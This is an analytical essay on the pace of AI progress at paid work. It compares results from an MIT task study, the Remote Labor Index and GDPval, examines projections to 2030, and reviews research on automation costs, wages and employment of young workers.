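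| **Best scores** | 60% (spring 2024), 71% (summer 2025), on 90-minute tasks | 47.6% (autumn 2025), 84.9% (April 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 2.5% (October 2025), 41.3% (November 2026) |

The length of the projects explains little of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. By the MIT study's equation, the frontier models of summer 2025 would succeed at 66% of tasks that take 11.5 hours, only five percentage points fewer than at 90-minute tasks. Even with a slope of −2, about as steep as for individual models in METR's data, the success rate on 11.5-hour tasks would be around 30%, which is 12 times the best score on the index at the time.

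The stricter standard explains more of the difference in results, but not all of it. Across all the models in the MIT study, the success rate falls from 60% at the minimally sufficient bar to 27% at the superior bar. An evaluator who can see a professional's finished work will also notice faults that a grader without that comparison might miss.

The remaining difference is mostly in the kind of work. A language model can describe an animated advertisement in 700 words, but to deliver one it has to operate several programs, look at the result and fix what is wrong. According to Brand and Burnham, the agents in the first tests also had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The researchers later extended the time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so these limits were not the main reason for the low scores.

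A client also needs every part of a project. One of the longest projects requires a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. If an AI had an independent 54% chance of getting each of the six pieces right, it would complete the whole project only 2.5% of the time. The MIT graders could accept a leadership programme with one weak section, but a client who ordered five animations won't accept four. An AI could therefore succeed at 60% of single pieces of work and still complete very few whole projects, even if the pieces are equally hard.

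### Longer projects are not harder for AI

The Remote Labor Index unexpectedly supports the MIT study's most disputed finding. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they took a professional, AI success rates were flat or slightly higher for longer projects. The researchers concluded that METR's measure, the time horizon, doesn't suit this kind of work.

Brand and Burnham attribute the result to the uneven match between AI's abilities and people's. A skilled person can quickly transcribe music or try out a real-time game, but AI couldn't do either. Digital art and coding can take a person hours, but AI sometimes finished the work in minutes. They suggest that many of the long projects take people so much time because of all the fiddly detail.

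The evidence is limited because the models succeeded at few projects. Fable 5, the best model in that analysis, succeeded at 15.8% of them, or about 38. A slope fitted to those results would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.6, given how widely the projects vary in length. A slope near zero would therefore be compatible with the MIT study's −0.27 but not with METR's pooled −1.08. Random errors in the freelancers' reported hours could have flattened the curve somewhat, although Brand and Burnham note that the hours correlate well with what the freelancers earned.

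This finding weakens two possible explanations for the flat MIT curve, the 700-word limit and lenient grading of long outlines. The Remote Labor Index has no such limit, and its evaluators compare the work with a professional's, yet its curve is also flat. Task duration is probably a poor guide to difficulty across varied work and a good one mainly in fields such as programming.

### A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months

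The Remote Labor Index shows AI improving much faster than the MIT study does. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a success rate of 41.3% in November 2026. That is a gain of about 36 percentage points a year, compared with 8–10 in the MIT study.

Because percentage points understate progress near zero, the last column gives the gains in log-odds.

| Date | Best model | Success rate | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
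|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 11.6 | 1.46 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 25.5 | 1.32 |

The last two gains are about the same size in log-odds, although one is more than twice as large in percentage points. Overall, the log-odds of success rose by about 3.1 a year, more than seven times the MIT study's release-date trend of 0.41. At the MIT trend, the success rate would have reached just under 4% by November 2026 and would have taken eight years to reach 41.3%.

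People who watched only the success rate had little warning of the rise to 15.8%. At about the time of that result, in mid-2026, HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, published for human resources managers, reported that the score had "barely moved" and was still below 5%. Mazeika and colleagues had foreseen that the success rate could miss early progress, and they also had evaluators compare the AI agents' work with each other's. Those comparisons already showed steady improvement in 2025, when almost every project still failed.

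Better working conditions account for some of the rise. By mid-2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the budget ran out. But under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, so the models themselves made a large difference. Leaked answers probably don't explain the rise, because the researchers keep all but ten projects private.

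Bundling several pieces of work into one project could account for more. In the earbuds example, the chance of getting a single piece right needs to rise only from 54% to 86% for the success rate on the whole project to rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. The trend for single pieces would then be about 1.5 a year, half the trend for whole projects. However, longer projects don't fail more often, as they should if bundling were the main obstacle, since they presumably have more pieces.

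GDPval is the better comparison for pace because its tasks, like those in the MIT study, are single pieces of work. The best success rate rose from 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That is a rise of about 2.5 a year in log-odds, or six times the MIT trend. Fixing formatting errors probably helped, and companies could practise on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, but these effects seem too small to explain a sixfold difference.

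Timing may explain much of the difference. Workers in the MIT study graded no model released after August 2025, while nearly all of the rise on the other two tests came from later models. AI may have started to improve faster since then. Noise in the MIT grades probably also made earlier progress look slower than it was. Only grading newer models on the MIT tasks could show how much each explanation matters.

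### A fast tide or several waves

The Remote Labor Index looks like a rising tide by the measure Mertens and colleagues use, because success doesn't fall as projects get longer. But it doesn't support their conclusion that AI is unlikely to overtake workers suddenly. A trend of 3.1 a year would take a task from 20% to 80% success in less than a year, and people get the least warning when success rises that fast on short and long projects alike.

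There may also be crashing waves that don't appear when success is plotted against task duration. Anthropic's previous model, Fable 5.1, succeeded at 17.9% of the projects, so the success rate more than doubled with one release. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing 3D objects and making animations and videos with sound, and such projects are a large part of the index. If most of the new successes were of this kind, freelancers who do 3D design or animation saw something close to a crashing wave, while others saw little change.

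Other tests also suggest that a new model can improve much more at some work than at other work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its July 2026 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and from 53.6% to 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows in 55 fields. The first gain is five times the second in log-odds. In the MIT study, by contrast, newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families.

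That evenness may be real for written answers, which all require the same ability to write clearly and knowledgeably. Whole projects also require particular skills, such as operating design software or checking an animation against a soundtrack, and a new model can improve suddenly at one of them. Researchers could check whether that happened on the Remote Labor Index by publishing the success rates of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 for each kind of project.

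## How far the projections to 2030 can be trusted

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 frontier models will produce at least minimally sufficient work 88–97% of the time on most text-based tasks. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress won't slow down, and they see several reasons why it might. But the newest model used for the projection dates from August 2025, and AI has since improved much faster on some other tests of paid work than it had on theirs.

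### Extending the line

To make the projection, the researchers put later release dates into their equation for frontier models. For a model released at the start of 2030, seven years after the equation's starting date, the log-odds on a six-minute task are

$$0.438 + 0.411 \times 7 - 0.308 \times \log_{10} 6 \approx 3.08$$

which is a success rate of 96%. For a 120-hour task the log-odds are 2.13, or 89%. The published range is slightly wider. The table gives the results for other dates.

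| Model's release date | 6-minute task | 2.75-hour task (the median) | 120-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 67% | 57% | 44% |
| Start of 2027 | 86% | 80% | 71% |
| Start of 2028 | 90% | 86% | 79% |
| Start of 2029 | 93% | 90% | 85% |
| Start of 2030 | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| Start of 2035 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% |

A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in success rates. On the median task, the yearly gain shrinks from about six percentage points during 2027 to three during 2029. At high success rates, about a third of the remaining failures disappear each year, so going from 90% to 99% takes almost six years, longer than the 4.4 years from 60% to 90%.

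For the higher quality standards, Mertens and colleagues project 2030 success rates of 85–96% for average quality and 78–91% for superior quality. They expect near-perfect success at average quality only around 2035. At the pace their figures imply for that standard, the 85–96% range would rise to about 98–99.5% by then, a failure rate of between one in 50 and one in 200.

The July range looks more optimistic than the 80–95% by 2029 projected in the April version of the study, mostly because it is for a year later. For the start of 2029, the July equation gives 85–93% on tasks that take from six minutes to 120 hours.

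### Six quarters of data and 20 models

The researchers group the study's 20 frontier models into six quarters, from spring 2024 to summer 2025. Their projection runs more than four years past the last quarter, about three and a half times as long as the period it is based on.

The trend of 0.411 has a statistical margin of error of about 0.04 either way, which moves the projected 2030 success rate on the median task only between 92% and 94%. This margin accounts for chance differences between the thousands of graders, but not for the possibility that another 20 models would have shown a different trend or that the trend will change later.

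Some of the researchers' other choices have little effect on the projections. Applying the same method to all 41 models, rather than only the frontier ones, would give a 91% success rate on the median task in 2030. The researchers also assume that the success–duration curve keeps its slope. Their data show a slight flattening, which may be due to chance. Extending it to 2030 gives success rates of 95% on six-minute tasks and 91% on 120-hour ones, so the gap between short and long tasks would narrow slightly more than with a constant slope.

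### The shape of the curve near 100%

The S-shape is harder to check because frontier models mostly succeeded at 40% to 80% of the tasks, a range in which many curves look alike. The curves diverge near 100%, where the projection ends up and the study has almost no data.

Mertens and colleagues tried one alternative curve, from a version of their model in which fatal errors occur over the course of a task, and report similar projections. They warn that other curves could give materially different dates for reaching a given success rate.

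The table gives a rough calculation of how much the projections differ depending on the curve used. According to the study's equation, success on the median task rose from 58% in spring 2024 to 70% in summer 2025. Each curve passes through those two points and then continues at a constant rate on its own scale.

| Curve | Success at the start of 2030 | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| The study's S-curve | 93% | 7% |
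| The fatal-error curve | 92% | 8% |
| The mirror image of the fatal-error curve | 97% | 3% |
| An S-curve that levels off at 90% | 87% | 13% |

The curves all project high success rates, but the last projects five times as many failures as the third. The choice of curve therefore matters for judging whether AI can work unchecked in 2030, though it probably doesn't matter for judging whether AI will be a useful assistant.

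Grading errors could produce the 90% ceiling in the last row. If a quarter of the graders' verdicts ignored quality and passed answers 60% of the time, even a model that never made a mistake would score only 90%. The measured success rate would then level off while AI kept improving, which would look like a slowdown. Workers might also grade more strictly as they get used to good AI writing.

### The case for an upper bound

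Mertens and colleagues give three reasons to expect slower progress. Companies may be unable to keep increasing the computing power they use to train models, chips are approaching physical limits, and better training methods may become harder to find.

Their evidence on compute comes partly from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The study covered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with its training compute, release date and developer. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79.

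Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the study's data, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. MIT FutureTech estimates that this growth alone would add about 2.9 to the log-odds. Better methods shared across the industry were worth as much as 7.5 times the compute, which adds only about 0.7. The researchers conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that progress there may slow significantly if compute stops growing so fast.

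Better methods could make up for this, but they may depend on compute too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they trained small language models with and without the main innovations of those years, they found that the innovations together made training only about eight times as efficient.

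The gap shrank when the researchers looked at scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, with the older LSTM design at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with more compute. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, their results account for a 3,360-fold gain. Most of it comes from the transformer, and some from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes help large models more than small ones. A company that can't increase its compute would therefore get less out of new methods, and might overlook the best ones because they can look unimpressive in small experiments.

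This evidence is indirect. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the analysis stops in 2023. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) extends the argument to a future in which AI does the research. If better methods help only at large scale, automating the research wouldn't bring unlimited gains until companies had built enough compute to use them.

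Companies might also slow down on purpose. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing comparable data and offering to work on shared measures.

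### Why progress could be faster than the trend

None of these arguments rules out faster progress, so they don't establish an upper bound. Progress has sped up before. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Extending a straight line through the earlier scores would have greatly underestimated the later ones.

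That change came just as the MIT study's six quarters began, so the 0.411 already reflects the faster pace. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason step by step and with more use of reinforcement learning. The evidence for a compute bottleneck mostly doesn't cover these developments. Gundlach and colleagues leave them out, and Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which doesn't capture the compute used for reinforcement learning.

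Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a very different account of recent progress, in which better algorithms have contributed more than compute. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute the models used. If Kaplan is right, AI could keep improving quickly even if training budgets stopped growing. Kaplan has data that outside researchers lack, but this is one company's description of its own work. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage would still hurt progress.

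Outside estimates of algorithmic progress, measured as how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same level of capability, vary widely. The highest is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an estimate nearer the middle of the range.

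| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | First stage of training, 2012–2023 | About 2-fold |
| Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson | Improvements shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold (from their total of 7.5-fold) |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models | About 6-fold |
| MIRI | The most efficient models at each level of capability, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

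MIRI's figure is so high partly because it measures how much less compute a new model needs to match what an older one could already do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson also found very large savings of this kind. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold. These savings make AI cheaper, but they don't measure how fast the best models are improving. Epoch AI's sixfold estimate is more relevant here, and it is well above the estimates that support the upper bound.

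### The year after August 2025

The best models have kept improving on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154. In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That 20-point rise in a year is faster than the trend since September 2024 of about 14 points a year.

If success on the MIT tasks sped up in the same proportion, the release-date trend would be about 0.59 a year instead of 0.41. Models would reach 90% on the median task in late 2027, a year earlier than projected, and 97% by the start of 2030.

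One record score is weak evidence of a lasting change, though. An earlier jump on the same index, with Claude Mythos, prompted similar speculation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pointed out that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may just have caught up. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so the company may have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which it couldn't do with every model. Todd also considered whether AI was making Anthropic's researchers three times as productive, but doubted it.

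Computers can't easily check office writing, so success on it may also rise more slowly than a general index or METR's time horizon, which now doubles about every 3.6 months. The best counterexample is GDPval, which shows a sixfold faster trend on office documents.

The projection describes what happens if AI keeps improving at its 2024 and 2025 pace. The evidence since then makes a faster pace at least as likely as a slower one, so "upper bound" is the wrong label for the projection.

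### Forecasts of other events

Other forecasts give dates from 2027 to 2040, but they aren't competing answers to one question.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, July 2026 | Frontier models write acceptable answers to most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time | 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people | From 2027 |
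| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, November 2026 | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

Mertens and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as more extreme than their own projection. The main difference is that the scenario includes the feedback loop in AI research, which a straight line in log-odds can't represent.

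The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, shortened its forecasts sharply in November. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

These forecasts conflict with the MIT projection. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks should write an acceptable staff roster almost every time. Yet the MIT equation gives a pass rate of only 86% on the median task at the start of 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right, the projection is much too low, unless graders reject many answers that deserve to pass.

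Erdil's date is compatible with the MIT projection, though it looks far more cautious. Full automation would have to include the 7,018 O\*NET tasks that the study left out. It would also require AI to find missing information, use other software and work without someone checking every result. Models could write acceptable text 93% of the time in 2030 and still be ten years from full automation.

Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree more directly about how soon AI could be better than any human expert. In a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an "intelligence explosion" producing such AI before 2029. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of a similar event a year earlier.

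### Grading newer models

The simplest test of the projections would be to give the same tasks to a model from 2026. MIT FutureTech doesn't seem to have published such results. The latest version on the study's web page is still the one that Mertens and colleagues released on 21 July, and Lorica linked to it when interviewing Thompson in October.

For a frontier model released in November 2026, different rates of progress since summer 2025 imply very different success rates on the median task:

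| Progress since summer 2025 | Yearly rise in log-odds | Success rate in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The study's trend | 0.41 | 79% |
| Faster in proportion to Epoch AI's index | 0.59 | 83% |
| As fast as on GDPval | 2.5 | 98% |

Distinguishing the first two rates would take about 1,000 gradings of the new model, fewer than the study's average of almost 1,500 per model. A few hundred would be plenty to distinguish either rate from 98%.

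Graders should see answers from the new model and from GPT-5 side by side, without knowing which is which. Otherwise, a change in their standards since 2025 could look like a change in AI. They should also grade some answers by experienced people. If the new model scored 88% and people scored 90%, the model would be close to the highest rate the survey can measure, and extrapolating the trend further would be of little use. If people scored 99%, the model would still have room to improve.

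The researchers have yet to cover 4,888 of their 11,536 tasks. They could add newer models as they do so, but they would also need to repeat some tasks they have already covered, because a better model could score no higher than an old one if the remaining tasks were harder.

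## From what AI can do to what happens to jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did get good at medical images. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, a November 2026 survey of research, reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products with regulatory clearance. But radiologists are in short supply, partly because the population is ageing, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month.

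Reading a scan is one task in a radiologist's job, along with checking the patient's history, judging how urgent the case is and signing the report. The MIT study measures only whether AI can do such tasks. Before this ability affects anyone's job, an employer has to find AI cheaper than a person and reorganise the work. The effect on pay depends on which tasks are left for the worker. Gradual progress in AI could lead to gradual change at work, but adoption could also lag for years and then happen quickly.

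### When replacing people pays

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when American firms would save money by replacing people with computer vision, AI that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks that computer vision might do, such as checking products on an assembly line. They surveyed workers about how accurate a person has to be at each task, then estimated what it would cost to build an equally accurate system and run it for five years. At the costs of the time, firms would have saved money by replacing people only on tasks that made up 23% of the wages paid for all 414.

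In their example of a small bakery, checking ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's work. Automating it for five bakers who earn $48,000 each would save 0.06 × 5 × $48,000 = $14,400 a year, far less than the cost of developing and maintaining a vision system. A bread factory would pay about the same for the system and save much more. The researchers use the term "minimum viable scale" for the size at which AI costs the same as people. If the system cost $100,000 a year, a bakery would need about 35 bakers to break even. If that cost fell by 20% a year, the five-person bakery would break even after almost nine years.

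High accuracy makes a system much more expensive. Halving its error rate takes more than 300 times as much training data, according to the study's formula. Thompson, one of the study's authors, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that even if costs fell by 20% a year, computer vision would take decades to become economical for firms.

In *The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings, some of the same researchers looked at how scale affects automation. The "last mile" is the work of adapting a general AI system to one firm's needs. They estimate that a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and that even a firm with more than a million employees would be too small to automate the last 15%. But if AI companies sold each system to a whole industry at competitive prices, automation would make sense for up to 88% of the wages,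 even if the AI got no better at the tasks.

Language models already come close to that arrangement, because millions of customers use the same few models and pay by the amount of text. Thompson and Saccocio point out that these models are far cheaper to start using than a custom vision system. The corner bakery can have a chatbot draft a letter to a supplier without building its own system. The 23% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much written work is worth automating.

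Using AI in a firm still costs money, even when the AI can do the task. The MIT study puts all the necessary facts in the prompt, whereas a firm may have to connect the AI to its customer records, decide what the AI may see and pay someone to check its work. Mertens and colleagues think these costs could limit adoption, especially in small firms.

### Automating part of a task

A firm doesn't have to choose between a person and a machine. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, also from MIT FutureTech, let firms choose how much of a task to automate. In simplified form, the total cost of the task is

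$$C = W(1 - \delta r) + \kappa$$

Here *W* is the wage bill if people do all the work, δ is the share of the work that suits AI, and *r* is the share of that suitable work the AI takes over. The AI's cost, κ, rises steeply as *r* approaches 100%.

To estimate *r*, the researchers measure how much uncertainty AI removes. Suppose a radiologist must choose between 16 equally likely findings and AI narrows them to four. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, that halves the uncertainty, so AI saves half the time.

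Getting the last part of a task right may cost more than it saves. The table gives an invented example of a task with a wage bill of $100,000, 80% of which pays for work that suits AI. Automating 70% of that work costs $20,000, and automating all of it costs $60,000.

| | No AI | AI does 70% of the suitable part | AI does all of the suitable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm pays for the AI | $100,000 | $64,000 | $80,000 |
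| Ten firms share the cost | $100,000 each | $46,000 each | $26,000 each |

A firm that pays the full cost itself does best with partial automation, but if ten firms share the cost, fully automating the suitable part becomes the cheapest option.

The study's results follow the same pattern. Firms that built their own vision systems would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly by automating tasks in part. The earlier 23% comes from a different model, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive. When many firms share a system, the proportion worth automating rises sharply, and firms that adopt it typically automate most of the task. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome and not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results for shared systems make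 this conclusion less certain for language models, which firms already share.

Keeping a person involved doesn't protect every job either. In Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026), a public interview from June, Thompson described an insurer that wanted AI to price car repairs from customers' photos. The AI couldn't match the quality of the insurer's staff, so the company had it fill in a form that a person then corrected. The AI sometimes mistook glare for a broken windscreen, but the process became eight to ten times as efficient. For the same number of claims, the insurer would need at most about an eighth of the working hours.

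### The expertise that remains

Automation can also raise or lower the pay of people who keep their jobs. Thompson and David Autor argue that the effect on pay depends on whether automation removes the hard parts of a job or the easy ones. Satellite navigation took over finding routes through a city, which was the most expert part of a taxi driver's job. Many more people could then do the job, and drivers' pay fell relative to other people's. Spell-checkers took over the simplest part of proofreading and left the harder work of improving an argument. Demand for proofreaders fell, but those who remained earned relatively more.

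Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give figures for two groups of clerks who lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks and kept counting and stocking.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
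| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay after inflation, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third while their pay rose by 39%. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled while their pay fell by 13%.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea across 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They counted a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have falling relative pay and rising employment, while those that lost simple tasks tended to show the opposite pattern. The number of tasks mattered separately, because occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

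The theory assumes that people in an occupation still have to do all the tasks that machines can't. This assumption was reasonable for computers, which took over some routine tasks and left the rest. If AI becomes good at nearly all written tasks at about the same time, it may take over both the expert and the simple writing. A teacher's pay would then depend on how much expertise it takes to manage a classroom, and a salesperson's on how hard it is to win over a customer in person. If someone's whole job is writing, little of it would remain and the theory wouldn't apply.

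### Why change could be slow or sudden

Firms often do worse at first when they adopt AI. In the Brookings interview, Thompson cited research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues on manufacturers, whose productivity fell and inventories rose before things improved. Their new processes were not as finely tuned as the old ones. Thompson's group saw a similar dip in the profit margins of large American companies outside the technology sector. Similarly, AI writes code faster than programmers do but can make more work for the people who review it.

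These delays differ between firms, which should spread adoption out over time. A company that has already organised its records can start this year, while its competitor may need until 2030. If so, even a sudden jump in AI's abilities would take years to affect the whole economy.

Adoption could also bunch together if many employers have the same standard. Suppose each firm starts using AI for a task when the success rate reaches some threshold. At the rate of improvement measured in the MIT study, going from 60% to 95% success takes a little over six years. If firms' thresholds are spread evenly over that range, adoption is spread over those six years. But if nearly all firms require between 88% and 92%, they will adopt within about 13 months of each other, even though AI improves at the same gradual rate.

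Firms may well set similar bars for adopting AI, because they buy the same models at similar prices and often follow the same professional rules. Thompson expects standards for AI to emerge over the next five years or so, which would reassure businesses and their insurers. That could remove an obstacle for a whole profession at once. Since AI would reach a fixed bar on tasks of different lengths at fairly similar times, many kinds of work could change in the same few years.

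Competition could have a similar effect. If one accounting firm cuts its prices after automating routine letters, its rivals may have to automate sooner than they had planned. A recession could also make firms carry out changes they had postponed, since they would need to save money and would already be hiring less. Both are plausible, but there is little direct evidence of either for AI so far.

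The last-mile article emphasises slow adoption, but it still predicts substantial disruption at first, as firms automate everything that already makes economic sense to automate. After that, it predicts that automation will eliminate fewer jobs each year than the economy normally loses.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known employment evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records on millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

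The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. That November, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put the relative decline at 16%, after controlling for shocks that affected whole firms. The decline was mostly in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, and leaving out technology firms didn't change the conclusion. Employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, not by paying them less.

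Payroll records show people's occupations but not whether their employers use AI, which Danish data do show. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023. They compared employment at these firms, and at firms without AI, with each firm's earlier trend. Relative to those trends, employment at the adopters was 11% lower than at the other firms by late 2025. The shortfall was 25% in AI-exposed occupations and 7% in others, and it came from less hiring rather than layoffs.

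The whole effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers. That is surprising if fixed costs keep small firms from automating. The low starting cost of language models may explain it, or small firms may find it easier to change how they work. The effect was too small to show up in overall Danish employment. Employment also fell in AI-exposed industries, but adoption accounted for only about a quarter of that decline.

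In Mertens and colleagues' account, workers can watch AI improve at their own tasks and prepare, which works for people who already have jobs. When hiring slows, a new graduate has no job in which to see this happening, and may know only that fewer firms are advertising.

### Other explanations for the gap

Young people's prospects could have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several objections to the payroll findings. The economy may have weakened in ways that hit exposed occupations hardest, and any general hiring slowdown hurts people at the start of their careers. The review also cites a 2025 study in which Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey.

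Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same gap in official statistics. For both young and older workers, they compared employment in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI with employment in other industries. The table shows the changes in 21 states from the year before ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025. The figure for older workers in other industries is derived from their other results.

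| Age | Most exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

Employment did worse in exposed industries than in others for both age groups, but the difference was much larger for young workers. Their employment in exposed industries, relative to other industries, ended up about 16% behind that of older workers. In the household survey, which ran to September 2026, the corresponding gap by occupation was about 12%. When the researchers gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, the gap shrank to 2%, which could be due to chance.

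They then repeated the industry calculation for two earlier recessions and their aftermaths, both long before generative AI. The gap was about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession. Young people apparently already lost out when the economy was weak in the jobs that employers can now partly automate.

One difference that might point to AI is that employment of older workers in exposed industries rose slightly this time, whereas in the earlier recessions those industries cut employment in both age groups. But the rise is too small to distinguish from no change. Meng and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the decline to generative AI from these data, though they don't rule out that AI contributed. They also couldn't rule out an effect of monetary policy.

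Unemployment among recent graduates is less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with previous summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed was nearly two percentage points higher, but it didn't rise significantly either.

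These results don't contradict the payroll study. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. That person may still earn less and miss the training that an entry-level programming job provides, so workers can be harmed even when the unemployment rate is stable.

Studies of firms that use AI disagree as well. According to Meng and Chen, one American study found that firms slowed their hiring of junior staff after adopting AI, while another linked use of GitHub's Copilot, an AI programming tool, to more hiring of junior software engineers. A Danish study found no decline among early-career workers specific to firms that had adopted AI.

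The evidence shows a growing problem for some young workers but no general collapse in employment. AI probably explains part of the problem, since hiring fell most in exposed occupations at the Danish firms that adopted it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large that part is. The data end too early to show how employers will respond to the models released in autumn 2026.

### What to do with several years' notice

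Mertens and colleagues describe the present as "a limited but potentially valuable window of several years" for workers, firms and governments to adapt. They advise governments to prepare for AI to improve across many occupations rather than for automation in a few narrow ones, but they don't propose particular programmes.

Thompson said at Brookings that if AI already does an occupation's work fairly well and gets a little better each year, governments and businesses can plan a transition for some of the people in it. Thompson worries more about places that depend on one service than about the United States as a whole. A city abroad that earns most of its income by answering customers' questions in English could lose that income quickly, even if AI's effects on a large economy are spread out.

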